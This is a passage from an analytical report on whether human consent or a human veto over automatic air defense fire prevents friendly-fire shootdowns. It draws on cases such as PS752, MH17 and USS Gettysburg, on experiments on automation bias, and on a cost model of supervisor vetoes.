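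Iran says that the crew moved the Tor 100 meters at 04:54, causing the misalignment, and then left it on standby until 06:07, five minutes before PS752 took off. The Government of Canada's team found this hard to believe. A Tor would normally drive such a short distance under its own power, and its direction doesn't usually need to be reset after such a move. An error was more likely after transport on a trailer, when crews normally switch the system off, but the team could not confirm that the Tor had been moved that way. It also thought that a unit on the highest alert was unlikely to have spent more than an hour on standby.

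The disagreement over standby matters because it determines whether the crew and their superiors had a chance to notice the error. Four airliners took off on similar paths between 04:54 and PS752's departure. If the Tor was working, each would have appeared to come from the direction of Iraq. The crew would probably have asked the coordination center about them, and officers there should have seen that the reported positions were wrong. If the Tor was on standby with its radar off, nobody had that chance. The Canadian team thought it more likely that the Tor was working, and concluded that the unit's superiors had very likely missed several chances to correct the error or remove the operator.

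The Canadian team also disputed Iran's explanation of the lost contact. Hajizadeh had suggested that jamming or an overloaded network might have blocked the call. The team found no evidence of jamming and considered overload more likely, either of the equipment or of the people handling the messages. It noted that an outage should have affected other units too, and that Iran had not explained why there was no backup.

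Canada's broadest objection is to how Iran limited the inquiry. Iran's final report blamed an "unanticipated error" in identifying threats, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, and its civilian investigators excluded the military's conduct from their scope. The Canadian team argued that the danger was foreseeable because senior officials had placed missile units on high alert beside an open international airport. Iran had already seen an American crew make a similar mistake in 1988.

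Canada was not a neutral party, since 55 of its citizens and 30 permanent residents died on the flight. Part of its evidence is also secret. But its criticism of the airspace decision rests mainly on flight records and published notices. Its account of the communication between the Tor and the coordination center is much less certain. Recordings from the vehicle might resolve the uncertainty, but Iran has not given Canada access to them.

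### Flights MH17 and 8243

On July 17, 2014, a Buk surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian government there and had been shooting down its military aircraft. Ukraine had closed the airspace below 32,000 feet, but the Boeing 777 was flying at 33,000. The Dutch Safety Board, which led the accident investigation, concluded in 2015 that Ukraine had sufficient reason before the crash to close the airspace completely.

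In November 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia over the deployment of the launcher, which it found had come from a Russian army brigade. The court could not establish who was in the vehicle, but thought the crew had probably meant to hit a military aircraft. In May 2025, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, held that Russia had breached its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft. That July, the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible and faulted it for not taking measures to identify targets accurately. Russia denies involvement.

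A Buk launcher normally works with a separate search radar and a command post. This one seems to have operated without them, and its own radar covers a much narrower part of the sky. Without the crew's testimony, it is impossible to say how long they watched the aircraft, whether they asked anyone about it, or whether they knew that airliners were still flying overhead.

The air defense crew's role is even less clear in the fourth case. Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, on December 25, 2024, while Russian air defenses were responding to Ukrainian drones. An explosion outside the aircraft damaged it, and it crossed the Caspian Sea before crashing near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard.

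Kazakhstan's preliminary report on Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, published in February 2025, described damage from metal objects but did not identify their source. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin told Azerbaijan's president that two Russian missiles had exploded about 10 meters from the aircraft. He blamed the presence of a Ukrainian drone and technical faults in the air defense system. Azerbaijani sources had identified the weapon as a Pantsir, a combined gun and missile system that can operate automatically. These accounts do not establish whether the system was in automatic mode or whether an operator selected the airliner, so this may not have been a case of manual fire.

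### What the cases have in common

| | 1812 | MH17 | PS752 | 8243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Manual launch | Probably manual launch | Manual launch, with permission required | Unclear |
| Last to act before firing | Exercise crew | Unidentified crew | Tor operator | Unclear |
| Where the error arose | Missile's homing and control of the area | Probably identification | Alignment, communication, identification and the decision to fire | Unclear; Putin cited technical faults |
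| Time available | Perhaps three minutes after launch | Unknown | 43 seconds before launch, then 17 | Unknown |
| Information that could have reversed it | Position of civil traffic beyond the drone | Civil flight data | Climb, speed and flight clearance | Airliner's expected arrival |

Three of the four shootdowns happened when crews expected an attack or were already fighting. At least two crews seem to have had wrong or incomplete information about the airspace. The Tor's display was wrong, and the Buk apparently lacked equipment that would have shown its crew more of the sky. Broken communications are documented only for PS752, although the Buk's isolation may have had a similar effect.

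The only factor clearly present in all four cases is that civilian aircraft were still flying within reach of weapons that were firing or ready to fire. Closing the airspace would have protected those aircraft whether a person or a computer fired, even Flight 1812, whose attackers never intended to fire at an aircraft with people aboard. After MH17, Dutch investigators recommended closing airspace in time and warning airlines early. The Government of Canada found that Iran had followed neither recommendation in Tehran.

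### Why the cases do not show that automation is safer

The deaths of 590 people are strong evidence that manual fire can fail disastrously, but they do not show how often it fails, because there is no public count of the aircraft that crews considered and let pass. Even the restraint of USS Sides and of one Patriot battery in 2003 became known largely because nearby crews had shot down the wrong aircraft.

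Even for one Tor on one morning, the error rate depends on when the unit was working, which is disputed. If it was on standby until 06:07, PS752 was the first departure its crew could have seen after the move, and they made one mistake in one case. If it was working from 04:54, they had let four other airliners leave, so the rate was one in five departures. If it had been working since Iran launched its missiles at 02:00, the rate was one in nine. Counting arriving flights would lower the last two figures. Yet if PS752 was the only target this unit fired at, 100 percent of its engagements were mistakes in every version, and comparing that figure with Patriot's 18 percent would be meaningless.

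Differences in traffic can also distort the comparison. Suppose that a manual crew and an automatic weapon would each shoot down one in every 10,000 harmless aircraft they met. The crew works near an airport and sees 10,000 airliners, while the automatic weapon is on a ship that meets 100. On average, the crew would shoot down one airliner, while the weapon would have a 99 percent chance of shooting down none. The weapon's clean record would reflect the light traffic around it more than its ability to identify aircraft.

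The equipment also differs too much for a fair comparison with a weapon such as Aegis. The Tor had a misaligned display and a failed connection, and the Buk was apparently operating alone. Better information might have prevented the crews' mistakes while leaving them in control of firing.

An automatic Tor might also have shot down PS752. A rule that allowed fire only at fast, low objects would probably have excluded a climbing airliner. But a rule that gave more weight to an approach from Iraq and the absence of a military IFF reply might have matched it, because the misalignment would have given the computer the same false direction of approach that it gave the operator. The automatic weapon would then have fired by default, whereas with the manual one the airliner would have survived if the operator had done nothing.

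Before a person fires a Tor, software selects which radar contacts meet the criteria for display as targets. The crew that shot down Flight 1812 chose when to launch, but the missile's seeker determined what it followed after missing the drone. Both cases involved automated steps and human decisions to fire, and counting them as only human errors or only machine errors would hide one or the other.

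## Experiments on vetoing a machine under time pressure

Researchers can compare consent with a veto more fairly in a laboratory than by studying the shootdowns. They can give everyone the same screen and deadline, plant a known number of errors, and change only what happens when the person does nothing. The experiments that come closest to this used small groups, simulated aircraft or puzzles.

### Consent and veto with several drones

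Researchers often call the two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared both with manual control while one person supervised several simulated aircraft. Management by consent produced the best performance.

An MIT experiment three years later gave a different result. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, asked 12 people to direct four simulated armed drones against a list of targets. Nine were Air Force officers or officer trainees, and all 12 had at least 90 minutes of training. Three people worked in each of four modes. In three of these, the participant gave every order to arm and fire, with help ranging from a table of times to suggestions for spreading out the work. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired by itself, and the participant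 had up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

The planted errors came from changes of plan. During each half-hour session, red messages with an audible alert told the participant to spare targets that were already on the list. The computer did not have this information, so in veto mode it would attack those targets unless the participant took them off the drone's route or vetoed the shot.

Veto mode did well on most measures. Drones spent the least time waiting for attention in this mode, and observers rated its users highest for understanding the current situation. Veto users also had the best overall scores, but in the busier session their scores were significantly better than those in only one other mode, the one with suggestions.

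Participants destroyed eight targets that they should have spared, seven of them in the busier session. They nominally had 60 chances to make this error, so they made it about 13 percent of the time. The results show no significant difference between modes (p = 0.878), although the paper's summary says veto users made more of these errors. People in the most manual mode also did badly. With three people and about 15 chances in each mode, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

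The mode that Mitchell and colleagues considered closest to consent performed worst. The computer pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested delaying some attacks, and participants spent so long requesting delays that they neglected the drones. This is evidence against that display more than against consent, because the suggestions concerned timing rather than whether a target was correct, so the result doesn't directly contradict Ruff's.

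Veto users answered routine questions as slowly as people in the most manual mode, a sign that they had little attention to spare. The researchers suggest that veto users had to work harder to keep track of attacks they were not carrying out. Across all modes combined, participants' failure to notice that a drone needed attention caused 63 percent of waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the busier one. Automation can save a supervisor the time spent entering commands, but a supervisor with a veto still has to notice when a drone needs attention.

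### Pilots who approved what they should have refused

Requiring consent does not guarantee that anyone checks the decision, even when the people consenting are professionals. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each scenario, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automated systems carried it out inappropriately. Pilots often missed these conflicts and let the computer go ahead, especially when time was short.

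The pilots were particularly bad at spotting errors in how the computer carried out an instruction, and missed these most often when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. The Patriot director who ordered his launchers to ready in 2003 seems to have been similarly surprised when the system also fired.

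The experiment had no veto group, so it cannot show whether requiring consent or allowing a veto catches more errors. But it makes the Tornado shootdown easier to understand, since that crew probably also consented to a wrong proposal under time pressure.

*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that pilots preferred consent to a veto, mainly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted toward a veto when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. In air defense these conditions conflict, because a crew may have the least time when the decision is most critical. In the same survey, 78 percent of the pilots said that automation had surprised them at least once.

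Mary Cummings, who worked on the MIT drone experiment, had described automation bias in missile retargeting in 2004. In 2024, Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 primer on human control, and Lauren Kahn published a survey experiment on the bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew a little about AI were more inclined to over-rely on it than people who knew almost nothing. This suggests that brief familiarization courses could increase over-reliance, but the respondents were members of the public, and their wrong answers put nobody in danger.

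### What a 30-second limit did

Shaw and Nave (2026) tested time pressure more recently, using reasoning puzzles. Their Wharton School preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Each participant solved seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer about half the time and a confident wrong one otherwise.

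In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People with access to it scored 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles and followed 80 percent of the wrong answers it gave them. Access also raised their confidence by about 12 percentage points. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, which is worrying for an army that trains crews to trust their system.

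The second experiment gave 228 of its 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Gupta (2026) cited it as a warning about war in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, published in the student newspaper The Stanford Daily. Gupta wrote that the time limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering to a faulty AI instead of overriding it.

People followed wrong advice 72.3 percent of the time with the time limit and 74.6 percent without it. In the pooled data from all three experiments, which seem to count the trials somewhat differently, they followed it about four points more often under the limit. The share of people who rejected the wrong answer and then found the right one changed more, falling from about 18 percent without the limit to 6 percent with it. The tripled odds compare following the chatbot only with these correct overrides. The 95 percent confidence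 interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly tenfold.

A supervisor with a veto also only has to stop a wrong shot, even if for a bad reason, whereas people solving the puzzle had to replace the chatbot's wrong answer with the right one. If rejections that led to another wrong answer are counted too, people under the time limit were about as likely to reject wrong advice as people without one.

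Under the time limit, participants followed correct advice 67.4 percent of the time instead of 80.3 percent. For an air defense crew, that would mean stopping more shots at real missiles. But Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people distinguished good advice from bad (p = 0.102). Some participants may also have run out of time, which the researchers scored as a wrong answer.

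In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group, and followed right advice slightly more often. They were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Crews have stronger incentives to be right, but they seldom get such quick feedback. The Navy's 48-hour analyses in the Red Sea were a slower form of feedback.

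### Why rare errors are harder to catch

None of these experiments had stakes like those of combat, and in all of them errors were common.

| | Participants | Planted errors | Time limit | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | 12, mostly military, trained for at least 90 minutes | Two or three in each half hour | Up to 30 seconds to veto | Hourly pay and a $50 prize |
| Olson and Sarter | 30 qualified pilots | One in every descent | Varied | Performance in a test |
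| Shaw and Nave | 1,372 volunteers with no special training | About half of the chatbot's answers | 30 seconds or none | Small payments in one experiment |

When errors are rare, a warning sign is less likely to mean that something is wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a track appears too slow for a missile in 80 percent of wrong engagements and, because of faulty readings, in 5 percent of right ones.

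| Share of engagements that are wrong | Chance that an engagement with the sign is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% |
| 2 in 11 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |

The sign is equally accurate in every row. But in the last row, if a supervisor stops every shot where the sign appears, more than 98 percent of those vetoes will be wrong. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a sensible estimate of the odds. But a supervisor who has learned to ignore the sign will also ignore it when the target is a friendly jet.

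Supervisors also get little practice when errors are rare. A participant in the drone experiment met several errors within an hour. If one Patriot engagement in 1,000 were wrong, the force would average one error in about 90 wars like that of 2003. Its crews would have to use simulators to learn what an error looks like, and in 2003 Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks. They would also have to stay alert through long watches, whereas sessions in the drone experiment lasted 30 minutes and kept participants busy throughout.

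Fear for their own lives might make crew members check more carefully than laboratory volunteers do, or make them unwilling to stop any shot. The volunteers expected errors and met them often, so their success rates are probably higher than those of a crew on an ordinary watch.

### When a veto helps

The earlier example of a supervisor in an empty and a crowded sky left out what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the share of the machine's intended engagements that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones that the supervisor stops, and *f* the share of right ones that he stops. *W* is the cost of a wrong shot and *M* the cost of a missed threat. (The letters have nothing to do with those in the formula for the veto window.)

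Without a supervisor, the average cost of errors per engagement is *p* × *W*. With one, it is

*p* × (1 − *d*) × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*

The supervisor therefore reduces the cost when

*p* × *d* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*

which is the same as

*f* / *d* < [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*W* / *M*]

The left side of the last line depends on how well the supervisor tells wrong shots from right ones. The right side sets a limit that depends on how often the machine is wrong and how serious the mistakes are.

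Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 were against friendly jets, although a person probably authorized one of those shots. Take that ratio of two wrong engagements to nine right ones as an illustration. If a missed missile and a wrong shot do equal harm, *f*, the share of right shots a supervisor stops, must stay below 0.22 of *d*, the share of wrong shots he stops. A supervisor who stops half of the wrong shots can then stop at most 11 percent of the right ones before he does more harm than good. If a missed missile does ten times as much harm as a wrong shot, the limit falls to 0.022 of *d*, and the same supervisor can stop only about 1 percent of the right ones.

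Across the confidence interval for Patriot's error rate, about 2 to 52 percent, the limit for equal costs runs from 0.02 to 1.1.

The chatbot experiments give an idea of how demanding these limits are. The table treats every rejection of the chatbot's advice as a veto.

| Condition in Shaw and Nave | Wrong advice rejected (*d*) | Right advice rejected (*f*) | *f* / *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.36 |
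| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.78 |
| Second, 30-second limit | 27.7% | 32.6% | 1.18 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.62 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 0.18 |

Only the group with payment and feedback would meet the limit of 0.22, and none would come close to 0.022. In the experiments, where about half of the advice was wrong, the limit was about 1 if both kinds of error are equally bad, and every group except the one given 30 seconds met it. People who are useful supervisors of an unreliable machine could therefore do harm when supervising a better one. These rates come from puzzles and don't measure how well a trained crew would do with a radar display.

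The consequences of each kind of error can matter even more than the supervisor's skill. Bertuccelli suggested that failing to launch a Patriot could lead to thousands of deaths, while hitting a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If a missed launch is 100 times as harmful as a wrong shot, even a supervisor who stopped every wrong shot could stop no more than about one right shot in 450 before the vetoes did more harm than good. That would help explain why crews kept using automatic mode after they had seen false targets, a question Bertuccelli raises in his slides.

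But *M* is the average harm from a missed threat, and many missiles would land harmlessly or face another defense. If a missed threat kills 37 people, as on USS Stark, and a wrong shot kills 176, as on PS752, the limit at Patriot's error rate rises to about 1.06. A commander with no supervisor would then do slightly better to switch automatic fire off. A supervisor who could tell airliners from missiles even moderately well would do better than either switching it off or leaving it on unsupervised.

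### How a shorter window changes the balance

A shorter window always makes a check harder to finish, but the effect on *d* and *f* depends on what the supervisor does when time runs out. Suppose a supervisor who finishes checking stops 80 percent of wrong shots and 2 percent of right ones. If he cannot finish, he either does nothing or presses the stop button one time in ten, regardless of the target.

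| Checks finished in time | If the check is unfinished | *d* | *f* | *f* / *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 80% | 2% | 0.025 |
| Half | Does nothing | 40% | 1% | 0.025 |
| Half | Stops one in ten | 45% | 6% | 0.13 |
| One in five | Does nothing | 16% | 0.4% | 0.025 |
| One in five | Stops one in ten | 24% | 8.4% | 0.35 |

If the supervisor does nothing when unsure, both shares fall together. He prevents fewer wrong shots as the window shrinks, but if a missed missile is as bad as a wrong shot, he never does more harm than good at Patriot's error rate. If he sometimes stops a shot because he is unsure, *f* rises, and in the last row it exceeds the limit of 0.22. A commander can avoid this by telling supervisors to let the weapon fire when in doubt, but critics could then say that supervisors have no real veto in most engagements. If a missed missile is ten times as harmful as a wrong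 shot, even the supervisor with unlimited time does slightly more harm than good, because his *f* of 0.025 is above the new limit of 0.022.

When a shot requires consent, an unfinished check prevents it, whereas under a veto the shot goes ahead. If the same supervisor finished half of his checks, he would prevent 90 percent of wrong shots but also 51 percent of right ones. At Patriot's error rate, and if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, that is worse than having no supervisor, which supports the defenders' argument for automatic fire in a saturation attack. If he had time for every check, consent and veto would give the same result in this model, but in practice a person who has to approve a shot may check it more carefully than one who only has to watch it.

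The 30 seconds in the laboratory studies fall within the range where critics and defenders disagree, but nobody should expect the results to apply to the 7 seconds available against the fast missile in the earlier example.

No values of *d* or *f* appear to be public for Aegis, Patriot, Phalanx or any other weapon in service. A military could measure both by planting errors in its simulators and recording every shot that crews stop, correct or not. This would be slow if the errors were realistically rare, because at one error per 1,000 engagements a crew would need about 20,000 engagements to see 20 errors. Planting errors more often would save time, but crews would expect them, and the test would overstate how many they catch on an ordinary watch.

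## Repairs after the accidents, and the friendly-fire cases since 2024

There are no public figures for how many wrong shots supervisors stop, so outsiders cannot compare their performance before and after a reform. But many of the reforms are public, and so are several later mistakes. A reform can give a supervisor more time to object, better information about the target, or clearer authority to refuse. The Navy and the Army tried all three after their accidents. Most of their changes help a person decide whether to fire, but far fewer help a person who has seconds to stop a weapon already set to fire.

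### The Navy after Vincennes

Crew members on USS Vincennes reported that the Iranian airliner was descending, although the ship's system recorded a steady climb. In endorsing the inquiry, Admiral Crowe suggested putting vital data such as altitude on the large screen that displayed the air picture, so that the captain would not have to look back and forth between displays. He also wanted the Navy to consider marking whether a contact was ascending or descending. A single altitude reading doesn't show a trend, so without such a marking an officer has to remember the last reading and compare it with the new one while several people are talking to him.

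The inquiry also recommended research into stress aboard such ships, and in 1990 the Navy began a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers built a prototype display for the captain and the tactical action officer. One panel plotted a track's height and range over time. Another listed the evidence for and against treating the track as a threat, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to explain away any evidence that did not fit. The second panel directly addressed scenario fulfillment by keeping the contrary evidence on the screen after the officer had made up his mind.

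The researchers tested the display with experienced officers in simulated encounters. Those using it asked fewer clarifying questions and took more of the appropriate defensive steps. Other researchers in the program trained whole teams to pass on information before being asked, and taught leaders to give short, regular summaries. These teams improved more than a comparison group.

Better displays and training can therefore help people judge a track under pressure. But the officers in these trials were deciding how to respond to a contact and did not have to interrupt an automatic launch. A plot of the contact's climb would help with either task if the supervisor had a minute. With only 7 seconds, as in the earlier example of the fast missile, there would be little altitude history to plot.

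### Weapon Safe

Patriot's clearest design change came after the 2003 accidents, when the Army added a setting called Weapon Safe. When it is on, operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track, instead of having to veto engagements they don't want. Hawley, who described the setting in Armed Forces Journal in 2011, says it has the same effect as keeping the launchers on standby "but without the downside".

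He does not name the downside, but the F/A-18 accident suggests one, since the order to ready the launchers also made them fire. Under Weapon Safe, the operators consent to engaging a particular track, so they should be able to ready their launchers while still checking that track.

A battery with Weapon Safe on has a person in the loop. When a crew runs out of time, Weapon Safe, like the consent requirement in the earlier model, should prevent more wrong shots than a veto would, but also many more right ones. It protects friendly aircraft only while it is on, and crews under heavy missile attack have the same reason to switch it off that crews had for choosing automatic mode in 1991.

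### Permission from the Air Force

When the Air Force took over the authority to fire Patriots in 2003, it left the crews with less time as well as less authority. Hawley writes that the Air Force still held that authority for every Patriot shot in January 2017. Requiring Air Force permission would probably have saved the Tornado, because the battery that shot it down was so isolated that it would have struggled to get permission in time. An air controller may also know where friendly aircraft are when a battery does not.

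Suppose a ballistic missile comes within a battery's radar coverage 90 seconds before impact. Bertuccelli's figures allow 20 seconds for detection, at least 10 for the crew to verify the target and 20 to prepare the launch. If the interceptor needs another 20 seconds to reach the missile, the crew has at most 20 seconds to call the controller and get an answer. A crew that spends 30 seconds on verification instead of 10 has no time left for the call.

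Requiring a battery crew to get a controller's approval before firing causes delay. Commanders can shorten the delay by authorizing fire in advance for certain targets or periods, but that returns the decision to the crew. The rule also works only if the crew holds fire when it can't reach the controller. Iran had such a rule in 2020, but the Tor operator who shot down Flight PS752 broke it by firing when his call did not get through.

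### Patriot training and the tests that followed

According to Hawley, the Army's most important change after 2003 was accepting that Patriot is not always right. Instructors added scenarios like the two shootdowns and taught trainees to question the system about its labels. The Army also added more checks on engagement decisions. These changes give supervisors a reason to doubt what the screen shows and a way to follow up on that doubt, both of which the 2003 crews largely lacked.

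Hawley's team wanted a larger change because crews arriving for advanced exercises often needed remedial lessons first. The team worked with the Air Defense School on a new course built around deliberate practice, with expert operators as instructors. Hawley reports in Armed Forces Journal that a demonstration with soldiers from an operational unit went well. Units could afterwards acquire extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which his team considered most important.

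The Army's personnel system made the problem worse. Hawley cites research suggesting that people need several years of full-time work to become competent at such a job, and says the Army often reassigned operators before then. He also reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, though he does not say how many or whether the operators were using a veto.

The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), found similar weaknesses. The 2012 edition of DOT&E's *Patriot* reported, from preliminary results of a trial of new software, that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements." Trials of two earlier versions had shown the same problem. The 2013 edition confirmed the finding after the trial ended. Many experienced operators had moved to deploying units before the trial,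 so the test unit was probably weaker than some others. But the transfers were also an example of the turnover that Hawley criticized.

The 2016 edition of DOT&E's *Patriot* still listed better training as an open recommendation, 13 years after the shootdowns. The detailed results of these trials are classified, and the public versions do not report that operators engaged friendly aircraft. The public versions support Hawley's complaint about preparation more than his claim that the same errors came back.

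Some of the untested conditions closely resembled those of 2003. Patriot's computer had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, yet in all three editions DOT&E asked for a flight test against such a missile. By 2016, the Army had postponed the test until 2021 because it had no suitable target. DOT&E also repeatedly asked for trials during joint and coalition exercises, and in the later editions specified that these include large numbers of different aircraft types. A crew that practices mainly against missiles may learn to shoot quickly without learning when to hold fire.

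DOT&E also recommended that the Army stop announcing target launches in flight tests. In one 2012 test, the crews were not supposed to know the launch times, but a mistake let them hear the test range's communications. A crew that knows a target is coming does not have to stay alert through a long, quiet watch, so such a test shows little about the boredom that worried the Army's air defense school.

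New software meant to reduce false tracks and improve identification sent too many IFF queries in tests that ended in 2016, and its IFF seemed to perform worse than the previous version's. DOT&E adds that the Army had already changed the software and would check the correction in the next trial. A repair to identification can therefore introduce a new fault, which crews won't know about unless someone tells them.

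| Repair | Supervisor's time | Supervisor's information | Supervisor's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude trends on Navy displays | Makes a check quicker | Shows a climb or descent | Unchanged |
| Navy team training | Saves time spent asking | Moves facts to the person deciding | Encourages others to speak up |
| Weapon Safe | Lets the crew finish a check before launch | Unchanged | Requires the crew's consent |
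| Air Force permission | Uses time for a call | Adds the controller's knowledge | Takes the final decision from the crew |
| Patriot training | May make a check quicker | Teaches crews to question a label | Makes doubt acceptable |

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Near midnight UTC on December 21, 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

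The Navy released a redacted investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's finding that the captain's decision to shoot was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". Press accounts do not name the Aegis setting, but the captain's decision suggests that the system needed human consent to fire. People therefore probably approved a wrong target, as in the Tornado shootdown, rather than failing to stop automatic fire.

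The crew mistook the jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The Houthis had responded to an American strike earlier than expected, and commanders had reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the captain, who raised his concern with his superiors. Later, people aboard Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed.

Several sources of information had failed or were degraded. Link 16, the data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening and had come back roughly two hours before the shots. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead was having radar trouble. The ship's identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system had been failing intermittently for weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had taken over while the jets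 were returning and did not know about the IFF fault.

A watch team that does not know about such a fault can be far too confident that a silent track is a missile. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 20 friendly aircraft in the air for every missile and that missiles never reply. If a working IFF system misses one friendly aircraft in 100, a silent track has an 83 percent chance of being a missile. If a fault makes the system miss half the friendly aircraft, the chance falls to 9 percent, but the symbol on the screen stays the same.

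If the jets were flying at 250 knots, a plausible speed for a jet on its way in to land, their speed would also have given the crew a reason to doubt the label. An aircraft at that speed covers 7.7 km in a minute, while a cruise missile at 1,100 km/h covers about 18 km. The Washington Times says that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the aircraft were friendly.

At 11:25 p.m., the minute of the first shot, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, who could have countermanded the engagement, gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. The two launches were about a minute apart, so an immediate order might have prevented the second.

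This was a failed veto, though it was one officer's veto over other people's decision to fire. It shows that formal authority is of little use if nobody turns a warning into an order in time. TWZ reports that people aboard the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so even a prompt order might have failed.

It is also unclear whether anyone tried to abort the second missile. The Washington Times says it deactivated before impact. Air Force Times reports that the jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out, felt it pass one or two plane-lengths behind them and watched it explode in the water. Neither newspaper says that Gettysburg's crew stopped it.

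Navy Matters (2025), a blog, relayed a claim that an electronic warfare operator had recognized the jet's emissions as friendly, but a known software bug kept his label from registering. He reportedly also called out "friendly" on the internal voice circuit, but nobody who could intervene took it in. If true, this would make the failure of communication worse. The blog published the claim about nine months before the Navy released its findings, and it should carry little weight without official support.

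U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of integrated training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup means speaking up firmly about a superior's or colleague's mistake. The Navy had tried to teach something similar through its stress research in the 1990s, but Gettysburg had operated with the strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days. Sailors who do not know other units' habits will find it harder to recognize when something is wrong.

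The investigation held the captain responsible for the decision but said that people at several levels could have prevented it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the group's accumulated risk. Sharing the blame is fairer than placing it all on the captain for giving consent, because he could not personally repair the IFF or decide how long his ship trained with the carrier.

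Officials told TWZ that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis and begun 15 training initiatives. The IFF problem also affected ships other than cruisers, and one officer said it existed "across the board". Fixing it on every ship may prevent more mistakes than replacing one captain, but the Navy has published no measure of how much crews have improved.

### Two drones, two opposite mistakes

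In February 2024, ten months before the Gettysburg shootdown, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at a drone over the Red Sea. Germany's defense ministry said that the crew could not identify the drone and had asked allied forces about it, but that nobody had claimed it. The drone was an American Reaper, and both missiles failed to hit it.

Hessen's crew had time to check with their allies before firing, so neither an automatic launch nor a window of a few seconds explains the mistake. The Americans had the information that would have reversed the crew's decision. The crew's authority to refuse to fire was of limited use because their allies' answer seemed to confirm that the drone was hostile.

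The defenders of Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, may have made the opposite error a month earlier. Nobody tried to shoot down the enemy drone that hit the base on January 28, 2024, killing three US soldiers and wounding dozens of others. Two unnamed officials said the defenders may have confused it with an American drone returning at the same time (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*).

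This preliminary account was published the day after the attack. If it was right, the defenders needed a way to tell the two drones apart, and a system that needed their approval would not have fired. An automatic system could have fired, but without reliable identification it might have hit the American drone instead. If the defenders never detected the enemy drone, the failure occurred in detection, before their judgment was involved.

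If a commander responded to Tower 22 by ordering crews to fire sooner at unidentified drones, an error like Hessen's would become more likely. The Navy's response to the attack on USS Stark similarly encouraged captains to fire early. Better identification of returning drones could reduce both kinds of error.

### Kuwait, March 2026

On March 2, 2026, during the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in what the military called an apparent friendly-fire incident. All six airmen ejected safely. CENTCOM's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" but did not name a weapon.

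Many readers would take that phrase to mean missiles fired from the ground. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) described the consensus as being that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, and treated the incident as a warning about automated weapons. It also mentioned a competing report that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

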